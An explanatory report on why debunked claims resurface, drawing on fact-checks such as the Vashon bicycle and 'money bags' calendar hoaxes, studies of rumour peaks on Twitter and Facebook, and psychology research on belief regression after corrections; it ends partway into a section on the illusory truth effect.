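# The resurgence of debunked claims, and whether AI makes it more or less likely

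## What counts as the resurgence of a debunked claim

False claims often circulate again after somebody has publicly corrected them. One long-running example is a photograph of a rusty red bicycle stuck in a tree trunk on Vashon Island, near Seattle. People post it with the story that a boy chained the bicycle there in 1914, went to war and never came home. A boy named Don Puz actually left it in the woods in 1954. In the Vashon-Maury Island Beachcomber's *Islander sets the record straight about Vashon’s bike in a tree*, Puz and his mother explained that the family had received the bicycle as a donation after a house fire, that he did not much like it, and that he forgot about it one day when he walked home with his friends.

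That account appeared in December 2009. By March 2012 the American fact-checking site Snopes also had an article on the bicycle, which came up in a discussion of the photograph on a First World War forum (ph0ebus and centurion, 2012). *The strange truth about fiction*, a note on Facebook's research site (Adamic, Friggeri and colleagues, 2014), reported that people still posted and reshared the photograph hundreds of times in 2013. The photograph was on Facebook again in May 2019. The next month, O'Rourke (2019), in *No, this bicycle in a tree is not a memorial* for the American site PolitiFact, and NewsMobile (2019) in India corrected the story within a week of each other.

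Resurgence is a new rise in the circulation of a false claim after it has been corrected and its circulation has dropped. The bicycle story is false and was corrected before the 2013 posts, but it is less clear that its circulation ever dropped. These sources show that people posted it in 2013 and 2019, but not how many posted it in between, and two fact-checks in one month are only weak evidence of a new rise.

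### Corrected, then quiet

A correction is any message telling people that a claim is false, such as a comment under a friend's post. A fact-check is a correction that somebody publishes after investigating the claim, and it leaves a dated record. O'Rourke's fact-check is typical. She quotes the claim, traces it to a Facebook post of 27 May 2019, sets out the evidence (mainly Puz's interviews with the local paper and a Seattle television station), rates the claim False and lists her sources. PolitiFact rates claims on a six-step scale. *MPCG* (2025), a paper on how misinformation evolves, defines the top rating, True, as accurate with nothing significant missing, and the bottom rating, Pants on Fire, as inaccurate and ridiculous.

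Other publishers arrange the same material differently. FactCheck.org, a project of the Annenberg Public Policy Center in the United States, sometimes uses a question-and-answer format. Gore (2026), in *Talarico's Campaign-Trail Absence Sparks False Rumor*, addressed a question about whether a Senate candidate was in a mental health facility (he said he had been at home with flu). Full Fact, in Britain, put the verdict in the headline of *No, radio waves didn’t cause the Spanish flu of 1918* (2026). News agencies and broadcasters also publish fact-checks. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Deluge of AI-generated and old content masks true impact of Hurricane Melissa*, produced by several European public broadcasters, opens with four labelled lines for the claim, background, method and rating.

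Google runs a search tool for fact-checks, from which researchers can extract each claim's text, date and rating. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) drew 111 claims about cancer from it, but only 84 were unique, so several entries can cover the same claim. Fact-checkers' archives also include true claims. Of the 4,761 rumours sorted by verdict in *Rumor Cascades* (Friggeri, Adamic and colleagues, 2014), Snopes had rated 45% false and 26% true, and the rest were mixed or undecided.

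"Quiet" is harder to define than "corrected". Friggeri and colleagues also followed "money bags", a chain message that promises money to people who pass it on. According to the message, the current month has five Fridays, five Saturdays and five Sundays, which happens only once every 823 years. Snopes' *‘Money Bags’ Calendar* (2010), dated 7 August 2010, is an early correction. Over the following year, copies on Facebook came in bursts, with long lulls when almost nobody posted the message. But it never stopped altogether, and a new burst could start from the few copies that survived for months. So "quiet" has to mean low circulation compared with the earlier peak.

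The length of the lull matters too. *Measuring Time-Horizon Engagement Effectiveness* (Rushing, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) divides a topic's history into equal windows of time and calls a window active if engagement reaches some threshold. A return is an active window that comes straight after at least *d* inactive ones. The topic must also have been active at some point before the lull, so that a first appearance doesn't count as a return. In one of the paper's worked examples, the engagement scores are 12, 10, 0, 14, 0, 0, 0, 15 and the threshold is 5. If *d* is one, the topic returned twice. If *d* is two or three, it returned once, and if *d* is four, it never returned. A count of resurgences therefore means little unless the required lull is stated with it.

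Their measure also does not distinguish false claims from other content. YouTube videos about the Super Bowl halftime show returned eight times by the same method. Calling a return a resurgence, as this report uses the term, requires separate evidence that the claim was false and that it was corrected before the lull.

### Four things that resemble a resurgence

Some false claims never disappear for long enough to count as resurgent. Rushing and colleagues collected up to 50 YouTube videos for each of 37 search terms and grouped them by quarter. Flat earth is hard to classify because it was active in 67% of quarters over more than eleven years, but the data also contain three returns after lulls of at least half a year. With so few videos, some quarters may be empty only because of which videos the search returned. The threshold for activity also depended on the topic's usual level, so a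 quarter with less activity than usual could be counted as dormant. Flat earth looks more like a claim with a standing community behind it than one that dies down and revives.

Journalists tend to call both kinds "zombie" claims, as in the Namibia Fact Check headline *Zombie claims resurface in August*. Scott and Khan (2023) apply the word to debunked stories that resurface year after year. The Africa Check fact-checker whom GhanaFact quoted applied it to claims that "just won't die" however often anyone debunks them. The word therefore leaves unclear whether a claim ever went away, which is a good reason to drop it.

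A **variant** is a reworded, translated or re-illustrated version that makes the same false assertion. The calendar message has many, because people kept the 823 years and changed the month. The October 2010 version was right about the weekdays. It flared up again in January 2011, and Friggeri and colleagues think this burst fuelled the version about July 2011. Searching only for the October wording would make it look as if one claim faded and another began, whereas counting both versions shows a single false assertion, that such months are rare, rising again. Counting both is better because the same correction refutes them. On average, one month a year has five Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays. A new variant is not always a resurgence, because people can launch one while the old version is still spreading.

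The February version is harder to classify by this test. In early 2026, people posted that February would have four of every weekday, supposedly for the only time in 823 years. Gulf News' *No, February 2026 isn’t a 'MiracleIn' month* explained that every 28-day February has four of each. The posts reuse the old 823-year figure with a different calendar pattern, so a fact-check about months with five weekends does not cover them. They are better treated as a different claim of the same type as the October message. However, they are plainly a variant of the 2021 posts, which made the same claim about February 2021, and Fact Crescendo's *Will the dates be adjusted again this time in February* describes it as the same claim resurfacing.

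**New claims in an old frame.** A frame is a recurring template, such as "this video shows event X", that different false claims fill with different details. One familiar frame is sharks in flooded streets. The original is a photomontage of a shark on a motorway, which deceived several media outlets during Hurricane Irene in 2011. People who repost that picture under the name of a later storm are reviving a debunked claim, because the old finding that it is a montage still refutes it. The dozens of AI-generated shark videos that Eurovision News Spotlight found around Hurricane Melissa in October 2025 make new claims, because the correction of the old montage does not show that any of them is fake. X users added a separate correction to one video of sharks in a pool, and PBS reproduced their note, which said that AI had made both the footage and the voice.

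The same frame can hold a true claim, so its reappearance alone is not evidence that a false claim has come back. During Hurricane Ian in September 2022, a property developer in Fort Myers, Florida, filmed a large dark fish with sharp dorsal fins thrashing in a flooded back garden. Fortune (2022) reported that the video drew more than 12 million views within a day and a good deal of disbelief, but it was genuine. 10News quoted an astonished Twitter user who had been debunking the shark hoax for more than five years.

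Frames seem to change less from year to year than the specific claims that use them. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,298 fact-checked claims from 2023 with 5,090 from 2024. The frame "media shows event" made up 12.3% of the claims in 2023 and 14.9% in 2024, but few of the 2024 claims shared much wording with any from 2023. The paper concludes that specific false claims do not recur from one year to the next. This conclusion is too strong, because a comparison of wording can miss a thoroughly reworded variant, and an archive of fact-checks has no new entry for a claim that came back without prompting a second article.

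People sometimes present old images as showing a new event. In August 2026 people posted a video of men escaping from mud as a rescue from the floods in Nepal. Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show Nepal Flood Rescue Of People Trapped In Mud* (2026) identified it as 2023 footage of workers getting out of a collapsed mine in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The footage was authentic, but the false claim about it was new, and nobody could have corrected it before the floods happened.

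A protest video posted the following month is a less clear-cut case. On 30 September an X user shared it as breaking news of thousands of Iranians in the streets, but Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show Protests In Iran In Fall 2026* (2026) traced it to 31 December 2025. The post may well have been right about the country and wrong only about the date, and Lead Stories described the video as "resurfacing". However, only the recording resurfaced. The claim that it showed Iran in the autumn of 2026 was new, so this was not a resurgence.

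Whether an old video's return counts as a resurgence can depend on what earlier posters said about it. In early December 2026, people shared a clip that they said showed panic after an Iranian attack on the United States. The clip had been online since at least late August, according to Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show Panic After Iranian Attack In U.S* (2026). The December posts count as a resurgence if people told the same story in August and somebody corrected it before it faded. If the August posters told a different story, the December claim was new, even though the video was old.

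### Circulation, belief and machines

Resurgence concerns circulation. A claim can also come back in people's beliefs, and in what machines store and repeat, and these can move separately.

In July 2011 a rumour spread that Facebook would start charging its users. Posts about it nearly stopped, but two months later a second version spread widely. By then many people were sharing parodies, one of which told users to dance the Macarena naked on the dining table to keep their accounts free. Friggeri and colleagues counted 8.6 million posts of the three most popular parodies, compared with 12.7 million of the original. Anyone who treated every post about the charge as a sign of belief would have counted a great many jokes. Rushing and colleagues make the same point about likes and comments, which can come from people criticising a claim or laughing at it.

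Belief in a debunked claim can also return when nobody is posting it. People who accepted a correction may drift back towards their earlier belief, which psychologists call belief regression. In research summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the effect of a fact-check weakened after about five to seven days. A claim can also spread again without anyone returning to an old belief. Namibia Fact Check attributes repeated circulation to people who have come across neither the claim nor the fact-check before.

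The AI systems discussed here are mostly language models, which developers train to produce text using a large amount of existing text, called training data. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the model until it becomes good at predicting how a text continues. A chatbot is a product built on a language model. When a chatbot answers from training data alone, it responds without looking anything up, using what the model retained from training, which may include a false claim, its correction, or both.

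A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain nothing. A model with a cutoff in June 2026 may have learned from Snopes' 2010 correction of the calendar message and from the many copies of the message itself, but it cannot have learned from the Lead Stories article of 3 December 2026. Kanaan and colleagues tested models on material about events after the models' cutoffs to reduce the chance that a model was relying on a memorised fact-check.

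Retrieval lets a chatbot use information published after its training cutoff. When somebody asks a question, software searches the web or another collection of documents and adds the text it finds to the model's input. The model then writes its answer from that text as well as from its training. A chatbot with retrieval could find the Lead Stories article on the day it appeared, or it could find only the posts that the article was correcting.

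In the experiments of *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), AI agents exchanged messages, kept private memories and searched a shared web. False beliefs could persist among them after the agent that had fabricated the claims withdrew. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) examined recirculation, in which models' published output becomes input to later writing by models. Complete false claims appeared more often in the resulting text but were explicitly endorsed less often.

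## How often false claims resurface after a fact-check

In most research on this question, researchers choose claims that fact-checkers have rated, collect the posts that make each claim and count them by day. They then report the number of peaks and the share of posts made on the busiest day.

### Peaks and burstiness

*Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter reveals graded effects of ambiguity* (Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger, 2025) defines both peaks and burstiness. A day is a peak if it has more posts than any of the seven days before or after it, and at least a tenth as many as the busiest day overall. Burstiness is the share of all posts that fall on the busiest day.

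Suppose people post an invented claim 20, 100, 40 and 10 times on the first four days of a month, then not at all until the 20th, when they post it 25 times, followed by 5 times on the 21st. The claim has two peaks, on the 2nd and the 20th. The 20th counts because no other day within a week of it was as busy, and 25 is more than a tenth of the busiest day's 100 posts. That busiest day had 100 of the 200 total posts, so burstiness is 0.5. If people had also posted the claim 60 times on the 6th, that day would not have been a peak, because the 2nd was busier and only four days earlier. A day with eight posts at the end of the month would not be a peak either, because eight is less than a tenth of 100.

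A claim that flares up once and vanishes has a "burstiness" score close to 1, while a claim that keeps coming back has a low score. Friggeri and colleagues use "bursty" in almost the opposite sense, for rumours that lie dormant and then become popular again.

Neither measure captures resurgence exactly. If the invented claim had drawn 50 posts a day from the 3rd to the 9th and 60 on the 10th, the 10th would count as a second peak even though people had never stopped posting the claim. The calculation also leaves out the date of the fact-check, so every peak may have come before it. Peak counts can therefore overstate resurgence, but they can also miss it when a claim that first spread very widely returns with a twentieth as many posts.

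### Rumours about Obama and Romney

Kauk and colleagues took both measures from Jieun Shin, Lian Jian, Kevin Driscoll and François Bar (2018), who followed 17 popular political rumours on Twitter for 13 months around the 2012 US presidential election. Eleven of the 13 false rumours came back, and none of the four true ones did. Kauk and colleagues report that the false rumours re-emerged 3.31 times on average and the true ones appeared only once. The 3.31 is probably a count of peaks that includes the first appearance, which would mean 2.31 returns. On average, the busiest day accounted for 18.57% of the tweets about a false rumour and 49.58% of those about a true one.

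Only four of the 17 rumours were true, but if truth had made no difference, the probability that all four would be among the six that did not return is about 0.6%. A bigger problem is that the 17 were popular rumours from a single campaign, mostly about Barack Obama or Mitt Romney, so they are a poor guide to health hoaxes or chain messages.

The 2018 results also don't show whether the rumours came back after a fact-check. The same four researchers had studied that in an earlier paper, *Political rumoring on Twitter during the 2012 US presidential election* (Shin, Jian and colleagues, 2016). They took 57 rumours from three fact-checking sites and found 330,538 tweets about them. Student coders sorted the tweets by whether they endorsed the rumour, rejected it or were unclear. For each rumour, the researchers then compared the tweets from before and after the first fact-check.

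Across the 33 false rumours with more than 200 tweets, the share of tweets endorsing the rumour hardly changed after the fact-check, going from 91.81% to 91.79%. The share rejecting it fell slightly, from 3.47% to 3.08%, although it rose significantly for 12 of the 33. The change was largest for rumours that began as satire. One claimed Romney had said he could relate to black people because his ancestors had owned slaves. After Snopes pointed out that the quotation came from a satirical site, the number of tweets mentioning "fake" or "satire" rose from 3 to 241, which was still only 3.1% of the tweets.

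These figures are proportions, so a rumour could have shrunk to a tenth of its size after the fact-check without changing them, if the remaining tweets were as credulous as the earlier ones. They do show that discussion on Twitter did not turn against the typical rumour once a fact-check was available.

One rumour in the 2016 paper is close to a clear example of resurgence. It claimed that Romney's campaign slogan was identical to one the Ku Klux Klan had used. MSNBC and The Washington Post reported it without checking and later apologised publicly. The apologies subdued the rumour for a while, but tweets endorsing it resurfaced within a month.

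Twitter users also spread some rumours by linking to fact-checks. Shin and colleagues found 858 tweets that cited or paraphrased a fact-check from one of the three sites. In 557 of them, the text repeated the false claim, and readers had to follow the link to see the verdict. Fact-checkers were partly responsible, because their headlines often restated the claim as a question. Another 43 cited the fact-check but endorsed the rumour.

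### Why a correction does not reach every copy

Friggeri and colleagues could follow individual copies of a rumour because several of them worked at Facebook. They searched for comments that linked to Snopes, and those from July and August 2013 led them to 16,672 separate uploads of photographs carrying a rumour. People had shared these uploads more than 62 million times.

People who had reshared a false rumour were 4.4 times as likely to delete their post if somebody had commented with a link to Snopes. This comparison is observational, and people with argumentative friends may delete more posts anyway, but the researchers compared posts about the same rumour, which removes some of the doubt. The link also slowed further sharing of the post, but only for a short time. Among posts of false rumours that received a link, 51.9% of the onward shares came after it.

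Few copies of false rumours received a link to a fact-check, about 3.5 in every thousand in the largest chains of shares. One photograph of the "money bags" calendar message was shared about 1.26 million times and drew 174,728 comments, of which 908 linked to Snopes. Corrections that people posted separately did little better. Messages explaining that Facebook was not about to charge its users reached about 5,000 copies, while the rumour reached millions.

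Every new upload of a rumour starts with no corrections underneath it, which matters more for false rumours because people upload them more often. False rumours made up 45% of Snopes' archive but 62% of the uploads to Facebook, while true rumours made up 26% of the archive and 9% of the uploads. That works out at nearly five uploads for each false rumour in the archive and just over one for each true rumour. False rumours were common on Facebook because of this repeated uploading, since each upload of a false rumour was shared less on average than an upload of a true one (108 times against 163).

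The researchers could only detect an upload if somebody had posted a Snopes link somewhere in its chain of shares, which could have distorted these figures. If each copy has a chance *p* of receiving a link, they would detect a chain of *n* copies with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a false rumour, that is about 29% with 100 copies and 97% with 1,000. Uploads with few copies are therefore badly under-represented. But true rumours drew links nearly as often as false ones, at about 3.0 per thousand copies, so this bias cannot explain a fourfold difference in uploads.

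Other studies suggest that corrections are better at quieting a rumour temporarily than at keeping it from returning. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* found that retweets of posts supporting a rumour dropped sharply once its truth or falsity was known. In *Caution*, Jung, Ross and Stieglitz (2020) examined five false rumours from the 2017 G20 summit in Hamburg, including one that protesters had attacked a hospital. The rumours that official sources denied early and forcefully were the most likely to stop. The tweets in the study cover only five days, so a rumour that stopped could have come back the following week without appearing in the data.

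Whether a correction seems to have worked can also depend on what researchers count. *COVID-19–Related Rumor Content, Transmission, and Clarification Strategies in China* compared media reports from before and after health authorities refuted four rumours. One was that Shuanghuanglian, a herbal remedy, could prevent infection. Before the refutation, 534 of 666 reports (80.2%) carried the rumour, compared with 5,685 of 45,657 (12.5%) afterwards. The proportion fell, but the number of reports carrying the rumour rose more than tenfold. The later period may have been longer, and interest in the virus was growing. Still, a refutation can dominate the coverage while more reports repeat the claim than before. For another of the four rumours, even the proportion rose, from 10.8% to 60.5%.

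### False claims or ambiguous ones

The 2012 election rumours suggest that false claims come back because they are false, or because of something false claims usually have, such as a shocking story. People may instead return to claims because they cannot settle them.

Mitra, Wright and Gilbert (2017), in *Credibility and the Dynamics of Collective Attention*, found a similar pattern in 47 million tweets about 1,138 news events. Events with lower credibility scores tended to have a larger share of their tweets in minor peaks of activity, with a correlation of −0.33. At least thirty people rated each event as it unfolded, and its credibility score was the proportion who called it "certainly accurate". The researchers counted tweets in ten-minute windows and defined a minor peak as a window busier than each of the three before it and the three after it.

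One example from Mitra and colleagues is the shooting of three Muslim students in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in February 2015. The authorities suggested that the killer had been in a dispute about parking, while many Twitter users called it a hate crime. Fewer than half of the raters were certain that what Twitter users said about the event was accurate, and attention to it revived repeatedly. Mitra and colleagues suggest that uncertainty keeps people looking for more information, though they note that repeated bursts of attention could instead make an event seem less credible.

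These revivals took place over hours, and the tweets about each event covered about a week, so the study does not measure resurgence. It also isn't about false claims, since the raters judged only one of the events inaccurate. It is relevant here because it gave later researchers a rival explanation to test.

Kauk and colleagues tested both explanations on 1.9 million tweets about 123 stories that Snopes or PolitiFact had rated. They classed 92 of the stories as false, 9 as mixed and 22 as true. To find tweets that made a given claim, they used a language model to score how close each tweet was to the claim in meaning, and kept those scoring at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. They removed tweets that linked to either fact-checker, used words such as "fake news", or contradicted the claim, so that they would not mistake a burst of corrections for a return of the claim.

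Of the 123 stories, 63 (51%) had more than one peak. The median was two peaks and the maximum was 31. All the stories had at least 3,000 tweets, and they included true and mixed stories as well as false ones. These figures are the best available estimate of how often widely shared claims come back, but the study did not establish how many of the later peaks followed a fact-check.

To find out which stories came back most, the researchers gave each one a rating *x* from −2 (false) through 0 (mixed) to 2 (true), and fitted the equation

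log μ = β₀ + β₁*x* + β₂*x*²

where μ governs the expected number of peaks. If falsehood brings stories back, β₁ should be negative, because truer stories would have fewer peaks. If ambiguity does, β₂ should be negative, because the curve would then be highest near the middle of the scale.

Falsehood alone was a poor predictor of how often a story returned. With only the β₁ term, the coefficient was −0.16 and not statistically significant (*P* = 0.287), and the model did worse than one that ignored the ratings. With only the β₂ term, the coefficient was −0.27 (*P* = 0.038), and on a measure that penalises added complexity this model was 6.6 times as likely as the falsehood model. The best model for peaks included both terms, and both were significant. Its curve is highest at about −0.4, between mixed and mostly false, so the stories that returned most had some truth in them but more that was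 wrong.

The ambiguity effect is better supported than the falsehood effect. It held up when the researchers changed the similarity threshold, the minimum number of tweets and the definition of a peak. The falsehood effect was inconsistent, and it disappeared when they controlled for features of the tweets and their authors. Only nine stories were mixed, which is limited evidence for the middle of the curve, although "mostly false" and "mostly true" stories also counted as ambiguous.

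Neither effect explains much of the variation between stories. The best model for peaks accounted for about 2% of it, and the best model for burstiness about 6%. Whether a particular claim comes back depends almost entirely on things other than its rating. *Studying information recurrence, gatekeeping, and the role of communities during internet outages*, a paper about social media in Venezuela, describes recurrence as common for all kinds of information, not just false claims, and more likely for material that was very popular the first time.

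### From one year to the next

The median story in Kauk and colleagues' data lasted 145 days, so the peaks are mostly weeks or months apart. Kanaan and colleagues compared whole years of fact-checks, 2023 and 2024, and concluded that frames recur but specific false claims do not. They wanted to know whether they could evaluate AI-generated claims by checking if the same claims later appeared in real fact-checks, which would work only if claims repeat.

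Each 2024 claim was paired with the 2023 claim on the same topic that had the most similar wording. The similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the words two texts share, with more weight given to rare words. The best matches averaged between 0.084 and 0.122, depending on the topic, compared with a baseline of 0.050 to 0.076 for matches with claims on other topics. Only 1% to 5% of the 2024 claims had a match of 0.30 or higher.

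That percentage is a poor estimate of how many claims came back. "Boy chained bicycle to tree before leaving for war" and "Young soldier's bike swallowed by an oak after he joined up in 1914" are variants of one claim, but they would score 0 because they have no word in common. Translations have the same problem, and the comparison covered only English. Different claims can also score high. Two claims that a video shows a flood share most of their words even when they name different cities.

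Comparing adjacent years also misses claims that return after a longer gap, such as the message about February having four of every weekday, which people posted in 2021 and again in 2026. And when a familiar claim returns, fact-checkers may share the old article or add a line to it instead of publishing a new entry that could be compared.

The evidence on frames is also weaker than it looks. Kanaan and colleagues wrote ten frames by hand after reading the 2023 claims, and called a frame stable if it matched at least twenty claims in each year and its share of claims changed by less than half. Seven passed, including invented quotations, false reports of an arrest and claims of electoral fraud. The three that failed were all too rare in 2023 to reach twenty matches, so the test is little evidence of whether they are stable. Together, the ten frames covered only 28.2% of the 2024 claims. A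 frame as broad as "statistic about a group" will also nearly always look steadier than the individual claims inside it.

Frames very probably persist. Researchers at the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public wrote in *Rapid Research Memo November 8* (2024) that rumours after that year's US election were often misleading "in one of five familiar ways". But the persistence of frames is not evidence that individual claims fail to return. Kauk and colleagues matched posts to claims by meaning and found that about half of the stories had more than one peak. The two studies can both be right if most returns come within months and only a minority of claims survive into a later year. The bicycle and the calendar message belong to that minority, but they are famous because they lasted, so they are not evidence of how large it is.

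A better measure would be the share of claims people send to fact-checkers that have already been checked. It would reflect what people encounter rather than what editors choose to publish, and software that recognises reworded and translated claims could count the repeats.

### What sets off a return

Elections are the best-documented trigger. *The diffusion of misinformation on social media* (2019), a summary of the 2018 study of 17 rumours, reports that false rumours surged again around Election Day and stopped abruptly after it. The summary suggests that this may reflect campaign tactics. Ordinary interest in the candidates would produce the same pattern, because it also rises before a vote and falls afterwards. Kauk and colleagues suspect that some people and automated accounts revive false stories on purpose, but they did not test this.

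The rumours rarely came back unchanged. People added new details and tied old rumours to current issues, for instance with a trending hashtag, and the stories became more exaggerated and aggressive over time. Websites outside the traditional press drove most of the false rumours, and some repackaged an old rumour as news. Readers of such an article see a current date and no sign that the story is a year old or that someone has already refuted it. Anyone searching for the original wording may also miss the fact-check.

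Some claims resurface when a date they mention arrives. A version of the "money bags" message about October 2011 appeared that January but spread very little until October, when it surged. Anniversaries may revive other claims. The Facebook post that prompted PolitiFact's fact-check of the bicycle story went up on Memorial Day 2019, when Americans commemorate their war dead. The story fits the occasion, but a single post cannot establish a link.

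Rumours often return without a visible trigger. Friggeri and colleagues saw dormant rumours revive after outside events but also apparently spontaneously, which they call a mystery. They could not tell whether a flare-up depends on people who have never heard the rumour or on people who know it well and retell it when something prompts them. If newcomers drive the return, a fact-check has to reach people who were absent the first time, but if the same people are repeating the rumour, some may have already seen the correction, and it matters whether they still remember it.

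## Why people believe a claim again after it has been corrected

Somebody who accepted a fact-check when a claim first spread may believe the claim again by the time it returns. Psychologists have studied three effects that could contribute. The false claim that playing Mozart to children raises their IQ can illustrate all three. A popular book spread it by misrepresenting a study whose researchers had neither tested infants nor measured IQ.

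Suppose someone rates a claim 7 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true). Their rating falls to 2 after they read a correction, but a month later it is back up to 4. This partial return to the original belief after a correction is called **belief regression**.

The **continued influence effect** occurs when people still use misinformation in their reasoning after receiving a correction. The father would show it if, an hour after reading the correction, he predicted that a friend's baby would do well at school because she hears Mozart every night. The effect can appear immediately after a correction, and he may show it while still rating the claim itself as false.

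The **illusory truth effect** is the tendency to find a statement more believable after encountering it before. It doesn't require a correction, so someone who knows nothing about the research may find the Mozart claim more plausible the second time they hear it.

### Two accounts of continued influence

In a 1994 experiment, Johnson and Seifert gave people a story about a warehouse fire that apparently started because someone had carelessly stored volatile materials in a closet. Participants later learned that the closet had been empty. They remembered this correction but still cited the volatile materials when explaining, for instance, why the fire was so intense.

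*Memory and belief updating following complete and partial reminders of fake news* (Kemp, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) describes two explanations. In one, the selective retrieval account, a question about the fire automatically brings the volatile materials to mind, while recalling the correction takes effort and can fail. Someone who remembers the correction when asked about it directly may not think of it when asked why the fire was intense.

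According to the integration account, the problem occurs earlier, when people read the correction. They may not notice that it conflicts with the story, or they may store the two separately. Their understanding of the fire then still includes the volatile materials, even though they know the closet was empty.

These accounts lead to different advice on whether a correction should repeat the false claim. If retrieval is the problem, repeating the claim could make matters worse by making it easier to recall. If integration is the problem, repeating it should help, because people need to think about the claim and the correction together to connect them. In three experiments with news headlines, Kemp and colleagues found that people remembered the true details better, and judged accuracy better, when they recollected both the fake headline and its correction. That fits the integration account,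 but attention could also explain the result, because people who paid more attention would remember more of everything.

Some people keep relying on a corrected claim because they don't believe the correction. In O'Rear and Radvansky (2020), participants read that the passengers in a minibus accident were elderly, and then read a correction that they were not. Over 40% of the participants who remembered the correction did not believe it. These disbelievers relied on the original version about as often as people who had never received a correction.

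### Remembering the claim and losing the label

Psychologists often assume that when people learn a claim is false, they store the claim with a "false tag" attached, as in "Mozart raises children's IQ: not true". People can forget the tag and still remember the claim, just as they can forget where they read it.

One explanation relies on a distinction between two kinds of memory. Familiarity is the quick sense of having seen or heard something before. Recollection is slower and retrieves details, such as where a statement came from or whether it was true. Recollection fades with time while familiarity stays relatively constant, so people may later recognise a claim without recalling that it was false.

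Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017), in *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*, tested this idea in conditions where recollection should be weak. They asked 93 students to rate 20 false claims and 20 true ones. After each rating, the students learned whether the claim was true, either from a brief statement or from one with a few sentences of explanation. Each student then rated the claims again either immediately, half an hour later or a week later.

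Belief in the false claims fell after the corrections and was still low half an hour later, but it was higher in the group that waited a week. Belief in the true claims rose and stayed up for the whole week. The students' answers to indirect questions followed the same pattern. For the myth that liars give themselves away physically, for example, students estimated what percentage of lies FBI detectives can catch from physical signs alone.

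The researchers repeated the experiment with 109 people aged 50 to 87 and added a group who waited three weeks. After a week, belief in the false claims had again partly returned, while belief in the true ones held. Between the first week and the third, belief in both moved back by similar amounts. People aged 65 and over held on to the corrections less well than those aged 50 to 64. The researchers had expected this because recollection declines with age and familiarity mostly does not. Detailed corrections generally worked better than brief ones, but they did not help the oldest group.

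Swire and colleagues attribute the difference between true and false claims to familiarity. After someone forgets the explanation, the claim still feels familiar, which favours the right answer if the claim is true and the wrong answer if it is false. But they did not measure familiarity directly, and their comparison was uneven. The students' average starting belief was 6.03 for false claims and 5.69 for true ones, so the scale left room for belief in the false claims to fall about six points, but for belief in the true ones to rise only 4.3. Belief in the false claims may have regressed more partly because the corrections had to move it further.

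### What people remember after a month

*Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment that measured memory and belief in the same people. The 612 Americans who completed all the tests rated their belief in 16 false and 16 true statements from 0 to 10. A control group of 202 received no further information. For each statement, the other 410 read a correction or confirmation that repeated it, labelled it true or false, and explained why, citing a reputable source. For example, the correction of the claim that mercury in vaccines can cause harm explained that the type in vaccines leaves the body quickly.

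Everyone rated the statements again straight away and a month later. Both times, the 410 also rated whether they remembered being told that each statement was true or false.

To measure regression, the researchers used an index:

b = (d − i) / (p − i)

Here *p* is belief before the correction, *i* is belief immediately after it, and *d* is belief after the delay. The father in the Mozart example went from 7 to 2 to 4, so his index is (4 − 2) / (7 − 2) = 0.4, which means the correction lost 40% of its initial effect. An index of 0 means that the full effect lasted, and 1 means that belief returned to its starting point. An index above 1 means that belief ended higher than it began, and an index below 0 means that it kept falling after the correction.

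The index doesn't measure how much the correction initially reduced belief. Someone whose belief fell from 9 to 1 and then returned to 9 has an index of 1, and so does someone whose belief fell from 5 to 4 and then returned to 5.

Averaged over the false statements, the index was between 0 and 1 for about 78% of participants, meaning that after a month their belief was between its level immediately after the corrections and its starting level. Another 12% believed the statements less after a month than immediately after the corrections, and 10% believed them more than they had before the corrections.

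People who remembered the corrections poorly after a month regressed more toward their original beliefs, with a correlation of 0.58. Memory therefore explained 34% of the variance in regression. The headline figure is 66% because the researchers adjusted for unreliable measurement. They calculated that even a perfect relationship would have produced a correlation of only 0.72 with these measures, so they divided 0.58 by 0.72 before squaring the result.

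The researchers also distinguished two ways of believing a false statement after a correction. In what they call dissenting, people remember being told that the statement is false but believe it anyway. In forgetting, they believe the statement and wrongly remember being told that it is true. The rest were unsure what they had been told. The percentages below are shares of all ratings of false statements.

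| What people who believed the statement remembered | Immediately | After a month |
|---|---|---|
| Being told it was false (dissenting) | 7.0% | 6.2% |
| Being told it was true (forgetting) | 4.1% | 15.6% |
| Unsure | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| All believed statements | 11.7% | 27.4% |

The increase in belief came entirely from cases where people forgot that a statement had been labelled false or remembered it as true. These cases nearly quadrupled, while dissenting, where people remembered the correction but believed the statement anyway, stayed about the same. If people had gradually stopped accepting corrections they still remembered, dissenting would have risen. In 78% of the cases where people remembered a false statement as true after a month, they had labelled it correctly on the first day.

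The experiment does not prove that forgetting caused the regression. Someone who has forgotten the correction but believes the statement may guess that the researchers told them it was true. The order of the two sets of questions did not affect the answers, but people could make that guess in either order.

Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, found the same connection for individual headlines. A month later, people still rated a headline as less accurate than they had at the start if they recognised that it had been corrected. If they had recognised this on the first day but no longer did, their ratings had returned to near the starting level.

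Swire-Thompson and colleagues also compared eight true and eight false claims, chosen so that belief in the false ones could fall about as far as belief in the true ones could rise. The average index was 0.49 for these false claims and 0.37 for the true ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Another analysis still found slightly more regression for false claims, though most of the original difference had disappeared. Much of belief regression therefore looks like ordinary forgetting, after which people drift back towards their earlier beliefs. Familiarity may also contribute.

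### Repetition makes claims seem truer

The best evidence that familiarity contributes to belief comes from experiments without corrections. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a paper on the illusory truth effect, describes an early one. Hasher and colleagues asked people to judge the validity of statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", then tested them again over the following weeks with a mixture of old and new statements. People rated the repeated statements as more valid than the new ones, whether or not the statements were true.

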